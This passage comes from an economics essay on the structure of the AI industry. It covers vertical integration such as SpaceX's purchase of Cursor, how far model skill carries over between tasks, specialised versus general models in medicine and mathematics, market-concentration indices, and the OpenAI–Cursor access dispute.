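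Owning several layers outright gives a firm more direct control. After its purchases, SpaceX owned xAI's models, the Colossus computers, the data from the social network X and Cursor's connection to programmers. According to Korinek and Vipra, a single owner may charge customers less overall than separate owners of the computers, the base model and the application, who would each add a markup. They also warn that a single owner can refuse to supply rivals at any layer where those rivals depend on it.

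Competition authorities might prevent some of this concentration. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities raised concerns in a joint statement about the control of inputs and about partnerships between AI companies. But companies can combine without a formal merger. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to act in advance, because the valuable knowledge may already have moved by the time authorities undo a merger.

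If base models were as expensive as Barnett supposes, even strong authorities would face an awkward choice between independent bases and faster automation. Requiring ten independent bases instead of one would raise the cost of his hundred models from $1.1 trillion to about $10.1 trillion. With spending of $1 trillion a year, automation would take about ten years instead of one. Some people might think independence was worth the delay, or even welcome the delay.

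An access rule, such as a common-carrier requirement, would leave one base model in place and avoid most of that cost. Korinek and Vipra suggest such rules, comparing them with the American law that forbids utilities to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. The rule would better protect specialised firms from unfair treatment, but the model's owner could still charge all of them a high price unless regulators also controlled prices. It also wouldn't make anyone else able to build the next base model.

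### Larger firms among AI's customers

Concentration could also increase among the firms that use AI, however many companies supply it. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether his argument will still hold with powerful AI.

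Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort exactly, so ownership affects how hard people try. A manager who owns the café could keep running it if negotiations with headquarters failed, and can therefore bargain for a larger share of what the effort earns.

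Let *v* be the value that a little more effort adds when the manager and headquarters work together on one café. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort is worth λ*v*, where λ is at least 1. If the manager works alone, it is worth α*v*, where α is between 0 and 1. The bargaining rule pays each party according to what it adds to the groups it could join. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for effort is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns one. Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when

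λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. If a manager working alone could get 20% of the value, directing the cafés together must make effort at least 60% more valuable to meet the condition.

Hayek's point applies to what managers know. If a manager's knowledge can't be transferred out of the café, local ownership works better. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café, because that one is useless without its own manager's knowledge. AI changes this by recording local knowledge in data and model weights, which headquarters can copy.

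Headquarters also has to cope with all that information. With *N* cafés, of which it can process only *K*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive the condition

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N*+1)/(*N*−1)).

With a hundred cafés and α still at 20%, a headquarters that can process twenty of them needs λ above 6. If AI lets it process all hundred, a λ of 1.2 is enough. The calculation is the same whether headquarters uses one general model or a hundred specialised ones.

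Hanson weighed two effects, easier management and cheaper contracts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the first and assume that contracts stay incomplete even between machines. If AI made contracts much more complete, independent cafés could coordinate without a common owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that knowledge can spread from large firms to small ones. A cheap specialised model with the expertise of a large chain's purchasing department would help a single café compete with the chain, especially where there is little to gain from running cafés together.

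The evidence is suggestive but comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart moved decisions about stock from its stores to its head office. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and other studies link growing concentration to spending on information technology. Retailing changed in many other ways over those decades, so it is hard to say how much of the concentration the technology caused. In a more direct test, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and it failed to make a profit.

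Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local because unusual cases lack data, a distant computer can respond too slowly, or the law requires a person to decide. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves. A commenter on Barnett's post doubted that one AI company could develop products for ten thousand different uses, since it would have to be enormous and would be hard to control. This objection would be weaker if AI made very large firms easier to run. The owner of a base model might then manage products for all ten thousand uses, each with its own specialised model.

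## Whether skill at one task carries over to others

Two of the earlier arguments rest on opposite assumptions about how much skill carries over between tasks. Barnett's example, in which a shared base cut the cost of a hundred models by almost 99%, assumes that nearly all skill carries over. The case for a small firm that outspends a larger rival on contract law assumes that the rival's training on other subjects, such as medicine, does little to improve its work on contracts.

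General models could succeed even if skill at one task doesn't carry over to others, because a developer could pay for a thousand skills one at a time and train them all into one model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models with many abilities. One general model could still dominate in the contingent world, but the share of tasks AI can do would rise only as fast as developers paid to add each ability.

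### Medicine

Researchers have compared specialised and general AI more often in medicine than in most fields, and the two best-known recent comparisons disagree.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that general models did better than products designed for doctors. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4% of questions from the American medical licensing exam right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. It also reports a wider gap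 in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

The general models also did better on real questions from doctors, where the clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) quotes this finding and gives the general point behind it as one big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. If other funders think the same way, specialised firms may struggle to raise money even if the finding is wrong.

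*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with newer general models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search). In the study, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which answer. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than the other system's, by 25 percentage points. They preferred Claude's and Gemini's answers about as often as the other system's, and GPT-5.5's less often, by 21 points, perhaps partly because GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

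OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. These are good reasons for caution, although the researchers were independent of the company and fixed their statistical analysis in advance. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and was also smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account.

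The earlier study has problems too. Feng and colleagues point out that its real questions came from an organisation's internal version of ChatGPT and that 12 physicians from one institution graded the answers. Each kind of AI therefore did better on questions that doctors had originally put to that kind, and doctors may well take different kinds of question to each. According to the *Nature Medicine* *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the earlier study's first version thought its design had "fundamental flaws" but accepted that its basic observation might be correct. The journalist Simon Spichak adds that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of AI improves patients' health.

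Neither study can show whether medical training caused the difference in results, because OpenEvidence is a finished product with its own sources and way of presenting answers. Its largest lead in the physicians' ratings, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. A firm could achieve much of that lead by connecting a general model to good medical journals.

A cleaner test compares a medical model with the general model it was built from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions about scientific articles, using McNemar's test, which counts the questions that only one of the two models got right. Most pairs, including Google's MedGemma and the general Gemma 3, showed no significant difference. The exception was II-Medical-8B, which did worse than the general Qwen3-8B. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found similar results for questions about HIV. MedGemma often came second,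 but the other medical models did not beat the general ones. The paper suggests that training on a narrow set of medical texts may weaken a model's broader command of language.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the kinds of image they were trained on, while general models did better on rare kinds. A hospital that reads thousands of chest scans might therefore want a specialist model for those and a general model for unusual cases.

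These comparisons don't prove that skill at law or programming makes a model better at medicine. A general model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text, so the comparisons mainly test whether training it on more helps much. For written questions, it usually doesn't seem to. That is bad for a firm whose only advantage is more medical text, but not necessarily for one with scans or patient records that no general developer has.

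### Finance, law and programming

The best-known case in finance is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained in 2023 on a mixture of general and financial text. GPT-4, released the same year, soon did better on several financial tasks. On one test that required calculations from company reports, it answered about 76% of questions correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. But GPT-4 was almost certainly far larger and more expensive, so these results don't show that financial training was useless.

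In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three specialised legal research products. It found all four about equally accurate, but the specialised products cited more authoritative sources. This resembles the result for OpenEvidence and suggests that the advantage of a specialised product is often access to the right documents rather than better reasoning about the subject.

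Simian Words argues in *Why domain specific LLMs won't exist* that skill carries over because intelligence in different fields compounds, so a model that learns something intricate in mathematics becomes better at reasoning elsewhere. The article's main evidence is that the large AI companies don't sell separate models for each field, and that GPT-5.4 beat OpenAI's specialised coding model, Codex. This evidence is weak, because a company might prefer one product for commercial reasons, and a newer model often beats an older one regardless of specialisation. Cursor's Composer 2 scored between two leading general models on Cursor's own benchmark, which shows that a firm can still reach the top group in coding by specialising, though Composer 2 started from a general base.

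### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

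General models overtook that result within a year. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. Both kept to the contestants' time limits and read the problems in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate them into a formal one. Harmonic, a start-up, announced the same score that month with a specialised system that wrote its proofs in Lean, so specialised systems had lost their lead but not fallen far behind.

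Progress on harder mathematics was faster still. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The problems have answers that a computer can check, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose good research questions.

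Mathematics gives fair support to the view that one general model will displace the specialists, but it doesn't show that skill carries over from other tasks. In 2024 the field seemed to need its own systems, yet two years later a model that also writes software and drafts letters had solved every problem on one of the hardest tests. That skill may have come from training aimed at mathematics, much as it would in a specialist. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its 2025 model extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving, along with a collection of good solutions and general advice about olympiad problems. Developers have invested heavily in mathematics because work can be checked automatically, which makes it easy for models to practise.

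Training a model on one subject and testing it on others measures carry-over more directly. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the copy trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of its general ability. However, when they tested more than twenty existing models tuned for reasoning, most of those that had become good at mathematics showed little gain elsewhere. Carry-over therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the choice of tasks.

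### Why benchmark scores rise together

Another kind of evidence comes from the scores of many models on many tests. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding, science and everything else, perhaps a single ability explains all the scores. Psychologists have made the same argument about human intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

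Epoch AI ranked models on several benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests in the same category. A model's score on a coding test therefore predicts its mathematics score almost as well as it predicts its score on another coding test.

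Researchers summarise all the tests with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variance (a measure of how much the scores differ) between models. With five tests, this average would capture 20% of the variance if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they all ranked and spaced the models identically. Factor analysis is a related method that uses only the variance the tests have in common.

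Three studies have found a large first component or factor. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

| Study | Models | First component or factor | After adjusting for release date |
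|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About half | Not calculated |
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96, counting settings of one model separately | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% of common variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and Zhu measured only common variance. Still, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks, so the pattern isn't specific to one dataset.

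Zhu tested whether the pattern extends to work that people pay for. He hid the scores on one of the four economic benchmarks and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead explained 81%, though some other prediction methods reversed that small advantage. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate group by the rule he had set in advance. A buyer who knows a model's overall score can therefore guess its score on simulated office work fairly well.

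#### How a common factor can arise without carry-over

A dominant factor is what one would expect if skill carried over, but it can also appear when nothing carries over at all. Suppose that a model's score on each test is *t* + *e*. Here *t* is higher for later models, because developers spend more each year on every skill separately, and *e* reflects how much a particular developer cared about that one test. If *t* has a variance of 4 across the models and *e* a variance of 1, any two tests have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With *K* tests that all have the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

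(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*,

which comes to 84% for five tests. If every model in the sample came out in the same month, *t* would hardly vary and the share would fall to about 20%. Developers in this example paid for every skill separately in both cases.

Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by subtracting the improvement expected from a model's release date. Much of the common factor remained, which is some evidence for a real shared ability. But Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. The adjustment also can't show whether the remaining common factor comes from skill carrying over between tasks or from differences in budget. A rich developer may spend more on everything than a poor one that releases a model on the same day, and the rich developer's model would then score higher on every test even if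 no skill helped another.

The choice of tests also affects how general AI appears. If four tests measure much the same skill, with correlations of 0.9 between them, and a fifth is unrelated, the first principal component captures 74% of the variance, although there are two unrelated skills. With only one of the four similar tests and the unrelated test, it captures 50%. For the same reason, a collection with a dozen written exams and one test of handling objects would make AI look very general.

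Studies with a different range of tests find more skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) breaks broad abilities such as language understanding and reasoning into several distinct ones. An earlier study found three factors and another found one. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that omit some relevant abilities. Zhu points out that the number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

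The choice of models may introduce an even larger bias. Almost all the models in these studies are general language models, because only those can take all the tests. A chess program or a weather model, for example, can't answer a law exam. The correlations therefore show that general models which are good at one task tend to be good at others, but not that building a model that is good at law would be a useful first step towards a good weather model.

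#### Signs of separate skills

Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in addition to the general one. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating software over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Most of them were versions of Claude, which fits the common impression that Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work. If skill carried over completely, that concentration would have made those models exceptional at mathematics too. Epoch AI treats this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems about right, since the component was only borderline significant.

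Krakauer found that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% in the new group. That would fit with reinforcement learning improving some skills much more than others, but the new group contained only four models. He also found that, once he removed the general factor, scores on different tests tended to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is mostly a product of the calculation rather than a sign of specialisation. When the general factor weights five tests almost equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

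Haznitrama and colleagues found a clearer limit by giving models the same puzzle in different forms. In one, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one version that showed the boxes as a picture, and 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, even though the text added no new information. People did about equally well with pictures and text. If skill doesn't carry over reliably from words to pictures within one puzzle, one should be careful about assuming that it carries over from one occupation to another. (The models were from 2025, and later ones may have closed this gap.)

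AI companies' spending is hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that they invest heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if general training already taught every skill. But the companies may be buying these environments because they have found that practice in one industry helps in many others. The cost and supply of such practice also affect how far AI could automate its own development.

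### Where specialised models still lead

Specialised models have kept a clear lead in some fields where the data look nothing like ordinary text, such as protein structure, which AlphaFold predicts, and weather, where models learn from decades of atmospheric records. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its weather model GenCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures it tested. The comparison was with a conventional physics simulation because language models are not serious competitors at this task.

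A narrow program can be far better at a task than an intelligence that is very good at learning almost everything else. Chess is an extreme example. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human player ever, is poor at chess by a computer's standards, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult.

These cases contradict the claim that general models will be best at every task. They are weaker evidence against the idea that general models will take over most paid work, because a general model can run a chess program or AlphaFold when needed, as a chemist does. The specialised model is still used as a tool, and its developer still has to pay to train it separately. How much this matters for growth depends on how many valuable tasks are more like predicting protein structures than writing reports. Drug design and control of factory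 equipment might be, but the tests in the factor studies hardly cover either.

### Best at the task, or good enough and cheaper

All these comparisons ask which model gives the best answers, but a customer may prefer a worse model that costs less. Take the earlier invented figures of 1 cent per request for a general model and 0.1 cents for a specialised one, and suppose that the general model makes mistakes on 5% of requests and the specialised one on 10%. If each mistake costs the customer *E* cents, the full costs per request are

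general model: 1 + 0.05*E*

specialised model: 0.1 + 0.10*E*.

The two are equal when *E* is 18 cents. A firm that sorts incoming emails, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, should use the specialised model. A pharmacy that checks drug interactions should pay for the general one. A list of the best models would rank the general model first for both tasks, even though the specialised model might handle most requests.

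Some very small models work well on one job. Researchers at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters to call software tools, and it passed 77.6% of the tasks in a benchmark called ToolBench. ChatGPT passed 26% with a standard prompting method. The small model uses less computing, but the ChatGPT score was for an early version, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best general models of 2026.

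The security company Wiz took a model with 1 billion parameters and trained it to find passwords and other secrets that programmers had left in their code. About 86% of the items it flagged were real secrets, and it found 82% of the secrets in the code. It ran on ordinary processors. Wiz compared it with traditional pattern-matching software, not with a large general model. For a firm that has to scan millions of files, though, the useful comparison may be with the software it already uses.

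*Orchestrating Intelligence* lists small vision models with at most about 2 billion parameters and small robot-control models with at most about 100 million. Steering a robot's arm with a trillion-parameter model would be slow and expensive, even if the model could do the job.

Small size is only an advantage if the quality is acceptable. *LiveMedBench* (2026), an automatically graded test of difficult medical cases, credits specialised models with getting a lot from few parameters, because MedGemma, with 27 billion, scored about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the scores were 5.9% and 6.4%, when GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%. A hospital would hardly choose either of the weaker models for this work because it was cheap. Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored 15.4%, so medical training was not even the best way to get a good small model. (Automatic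 grading has its own problems. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 showed a strong preference for its own answers.)

Cheap specialists can also owe much of their skill to a general model. NVIDIA trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to judge how serious the problems in a piece of code were, using GPT-4 as its teacher. The small model did better than a general model more than forty times its size. It is cheap to run, which favours using specialists, but its knowledge came from a general model that had already cost far more to train. If most small models learn this way, firms can sell them cheaply only while somebody keeps paying for better teachers and allows others to learn from them.

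## Who captures the income when many models are sold

The fee for a specialised model is usually split among several firms. The firm that sells the application passes part of the fee to the owner of a base model, who pays the owner of a data centre, who has already paid a chip maker. Google DeepMind's first Gemini model, for example, cost an estimated $630 million to train. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, about three-quarters of that went to computing and the rest to staff.

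How much income a firm can keep depends largely on whether its customers could buy the same thing elsewhere, and therefore on how many competitors it has at its own layer.

### Measuring concentration at each layer

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred application firms with 1% each score 100 × 1² = 100. If those firms' base models come from three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, the base-model market scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. American competition authorities regard a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is about 2.6 for the base models.

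In 2023, the generative AI market was much more concentrated when measured by base model than by seller. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI that year, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. The squares of these shares, which are summed to measure concentration, add up to 2,470. The remaining 24% adds almost nothing if very many firms share it, and 576 if one firm has it all. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. If Microsoft's share is counted as OpenAI's, OpenAI had 69% and the score is at least 4,810.

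The same calculation gives rough scores for the other layers. The chip figure comes from a February 2024 Wells Fargo estimate, and the figure for computing capacity uses Epoch AI's estimate of who owns it.

| Layer | Shares | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia 98% of graphics processors for data centres | Early 2024 | At least 9,604 |
| Computing capacity | Five owners with 71% between them | End of 2025 | At least 1,008 |
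| Base models | OpenAI 69%, Google 7% | 2023 | 4,810 to 5,386 |
| AI products | ChatGPT 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | 2023 | 2,470 to 3,046 |

Computing capacity has a surprisingly low minimum concentration score of 1,008, calculated by giving the five owners equal shares of 14.2% each (5 × 14.2²). The true score is higher if their shares are unequal. But some owners need much of their capacity for their own models, so the rental market a start-up faces may be more concentrated than ownership is. The score for chips overstates concentration because it leaves out other kinds of processor, including those that Google designs for itself.

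The figures for base models and products are the oldest and the most likely to mislead. OpenAI's models accounted for more than two-thirds of the spending in 2023, but by August 2026 they handled only about 5% of the traffic in the programming tool Cursor. The Cursor figure measures traffic rather than spending, and a single tool is a poor guide to the whole market.

A company's share of revenue can also be a misleading measure of how much it produces. Moggi argues that the very high revenue per employee at leading AI companies reflects pricing power and control of proprietary knowledge, rather than a clearly defined increase in output. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees answers a billion requests a year at $1 each, earning $1 million per employee. If it doubles its price and loses a fifth of its requests, it earns $1.6 million per employee while answering fewer requests. Moggi's argument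 is a good reason not to treat revenue as a measure of what AI adds to the economy, though it doesn't show that prices are too high.

### Frequent changes of leader

The original GPT-4 was the most capable language model from its release in March 2023 until at least February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the leading company will stay ahead, but much weaker evidence against concentration, because the same few companies can take turns leading. Suppose there are only three suppliers, and the one with the best model always gets 50% of sales, the next 30% and the last 20%. The lead could change every seven weeks for years, and the index would stay at 3,800. Even if each company's share averaged out to a third over the whole period, the index calculated from those averages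 would be 3,333, the lowest possible with three suppliers. It could fall further only if a fourth or fifth supplier entered the market and lasted.

A high score on the index can still go with low prices, because the index measures how sales are divided, not how hard the sellers compete. If customers can switch at once, the company in third place has a strong reason to undercut the other two, and the leader knows that it may fall to third within months.

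Specialised firms benefit less than other customers from the turnover in models, because a firm that has spent months adapting one base model can't start again every seven weeks. Cursor, for example, used the same base model for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

#### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge, since anyone can download one and run it for the cost of the computing. The further open models lag behind the leading ones, the more those developers can charge.

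Open models took roughly 11 to 19 months to catch up with the original GPT-4. In February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release, the best open models surveyed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* scored 78.8% and 77.4% on MMLU, a broad test covering 57 subjects, while GPT-4 scored 90.1%. By October 2024, INET included Meta, which published its models' weights, among the companies that had surpassed the original GPT-4.

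The lag has consequences for income that are easy to work out. Say a developer spends $1 billion on a new model, and customers pay $100 million a month above running costs for the things only that model can do. Once an open model can do them too, the extra income stops. With a lag of 19 months the developer collects $1.9 billion, and with a lag of 11 months it collects $1.1 billion. If the lag falls below ten months, it doesn't recover its investment. Customers therefore gain from a shorter lag in the short run, but a very short one could leave nobody willing to pay for the next advance. (The developer might still recover its money by selling to customers who never switch.)

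A company that can't recover its costs through a technical lead may look for other income, for example by also owning the application or the computers.

### Cursor before and after its sale

Cursor started out selling access to other companies' models. Programmers liked it partly because it let them choose among suppliers, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). But its suppliers were also its competitors, so it built models of its own.

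#### What Cursor could supply itself

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built Composer 2 from an existing model. Cursor compared several base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor then trained the model further on a large dataset, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning in simulated versions of its own product. Besides rewarding working code, it penalised behaviour such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, or taking a long time over easy requests.

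In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Cursor varied the amount of further training on code, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also performed better after the reinforcement learning. Cursor's spending on adaptation therefore probably improved its model, rather than only changing the model's style.

Cursor also knew what programmers ask for. It built its own benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions, and the typical task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. Its instructions were also much shorter and vaguer than those in the public tests. A base-model company can buy more chips more easily than it can buy a record of how people use another firm's product, so this knowledge gives an application firm some bargaining power. However, a supplier that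 sells its own coding tool can collect similar records.

According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's cost of serving Composer 2, its specialised model, is lower than the prices of the leading models. Those prices may include a markup. If a rival's model costs $5 to run and sells for $10, Cursor would save $5 by running its own model at the same $5 cost, even if specialisation made that model no more efficient. Avoiding a supplier's markup can be reason enough to build a specialised model, but for the economy as a whole it moves income from one company to another and saves no computing.

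#### Who still had to be paid

A specialised firm can have many suppliers even when its base model is free. The weights of Kimi K2.5 were free to download, but Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for training and inference, under an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The statement does not include prices. Cursor also trained on Nvidia chips.

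Computing was the hardest input for Cursor to get. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that when Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said a shortage of processing capacity was limiting its models. SpaceX later bought the company for $60 billion, which is strong evidence that an application firm can be worth a great deal even when it depends on others for models and computers. Cursor's owners captured that value by selling, and they took payment entirely in shares of SpaceX, which owned the computers.

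Cursor, the best-known specialised coding company, went from adapting someone else's base model to helping train one. In June, days after the deal was announced, it presented a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on over 100,000 graphics processors. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that scale was now the only lasting protection against competitors, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). He had an interest in saying this, having just agreed to sell to a company with an enormous data centre, and sceptics questioned his claims about the size of rival models. But Cursor was acting on this belief, and a month later it was preparing its first joint model with SpaceX's AI unit to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*.

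A different risk appeared in November, when Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees had investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the committees knew of no American open model with the price and performance the market wanted. Moonshot couldn't take back the weights it had published, but a government can make them harder to use. Cursor's parent company had its own models by then, but an independent legal or medical start-up in the same position would have had to pay an American supplier or accept a weaker base model.

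#### The dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI wanted to end Cursor's access to its models after the sale partly because of who would profit from their output. OpenAI wrote that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had broken OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models. A supplier that sells answers to a competitor may help that competitor catch up, which shortens the time during which the supplier can charge more than its running costs.

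Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that programmers who connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor would still have lost some features, including autocomplete and background agents. They would also have had to pay OpenAI separately for every request.

Nobody lost access in the end. The agreement the companies announced in December even included the Astra models, which OpenAI had said it would withhold. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible, and that it contained stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

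TechCrunch suggested some possible commercial motives, which Clubic repeats as guesses. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion, and might also like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Anthropic already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to press reports. That would come to $15 billion a year, though this is not an audited total.

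The outcome is only mildly encouraging for independent specialised firms, because Cursor was negotiating as part of SpaceX.

The sale of Cursor to SpaceX would hardly change the concentration index. Suppose SpaceX had 10% of base-model sales and no coding tool, while Cursor had 30% of coding-tool sales. The purchase would leave both layers' scores unchanged, because the market shares within each layer would stay the same. If SpaceX already had a coding tool with, say, 2% of sales, the coding-tool layer's score would rise by 2 × 30 × 2 = 120. Neither calculation includes the most important change, which is that a company selling base models now decides how a popular coding tool presents its competitors' models. So far SpaceX has kept those models available.

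### Whether savings reach customers

Suppose better software cuts the cost of answering a request from 10 cents to 5. If the base-model suppliers compete hard, they lower their price by 5 cents, and if the application firms compete too, users pay 5 cents less. If the suppliers can keep charging 10 cents, they keep the whole saving. The application layer might still have a hundred equal firms and a concentration score of 100, but those firms would have no saving to pass on to users.

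Data up to late 2024 suggest that users received most of the savings. In early 2024 OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4's output, close to its estimated running cost. According to INET, the cost of generating output fell by 92% between the release of GPT-4 and October 2024, or about 80% a year. Some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs, which would have left them little markup.

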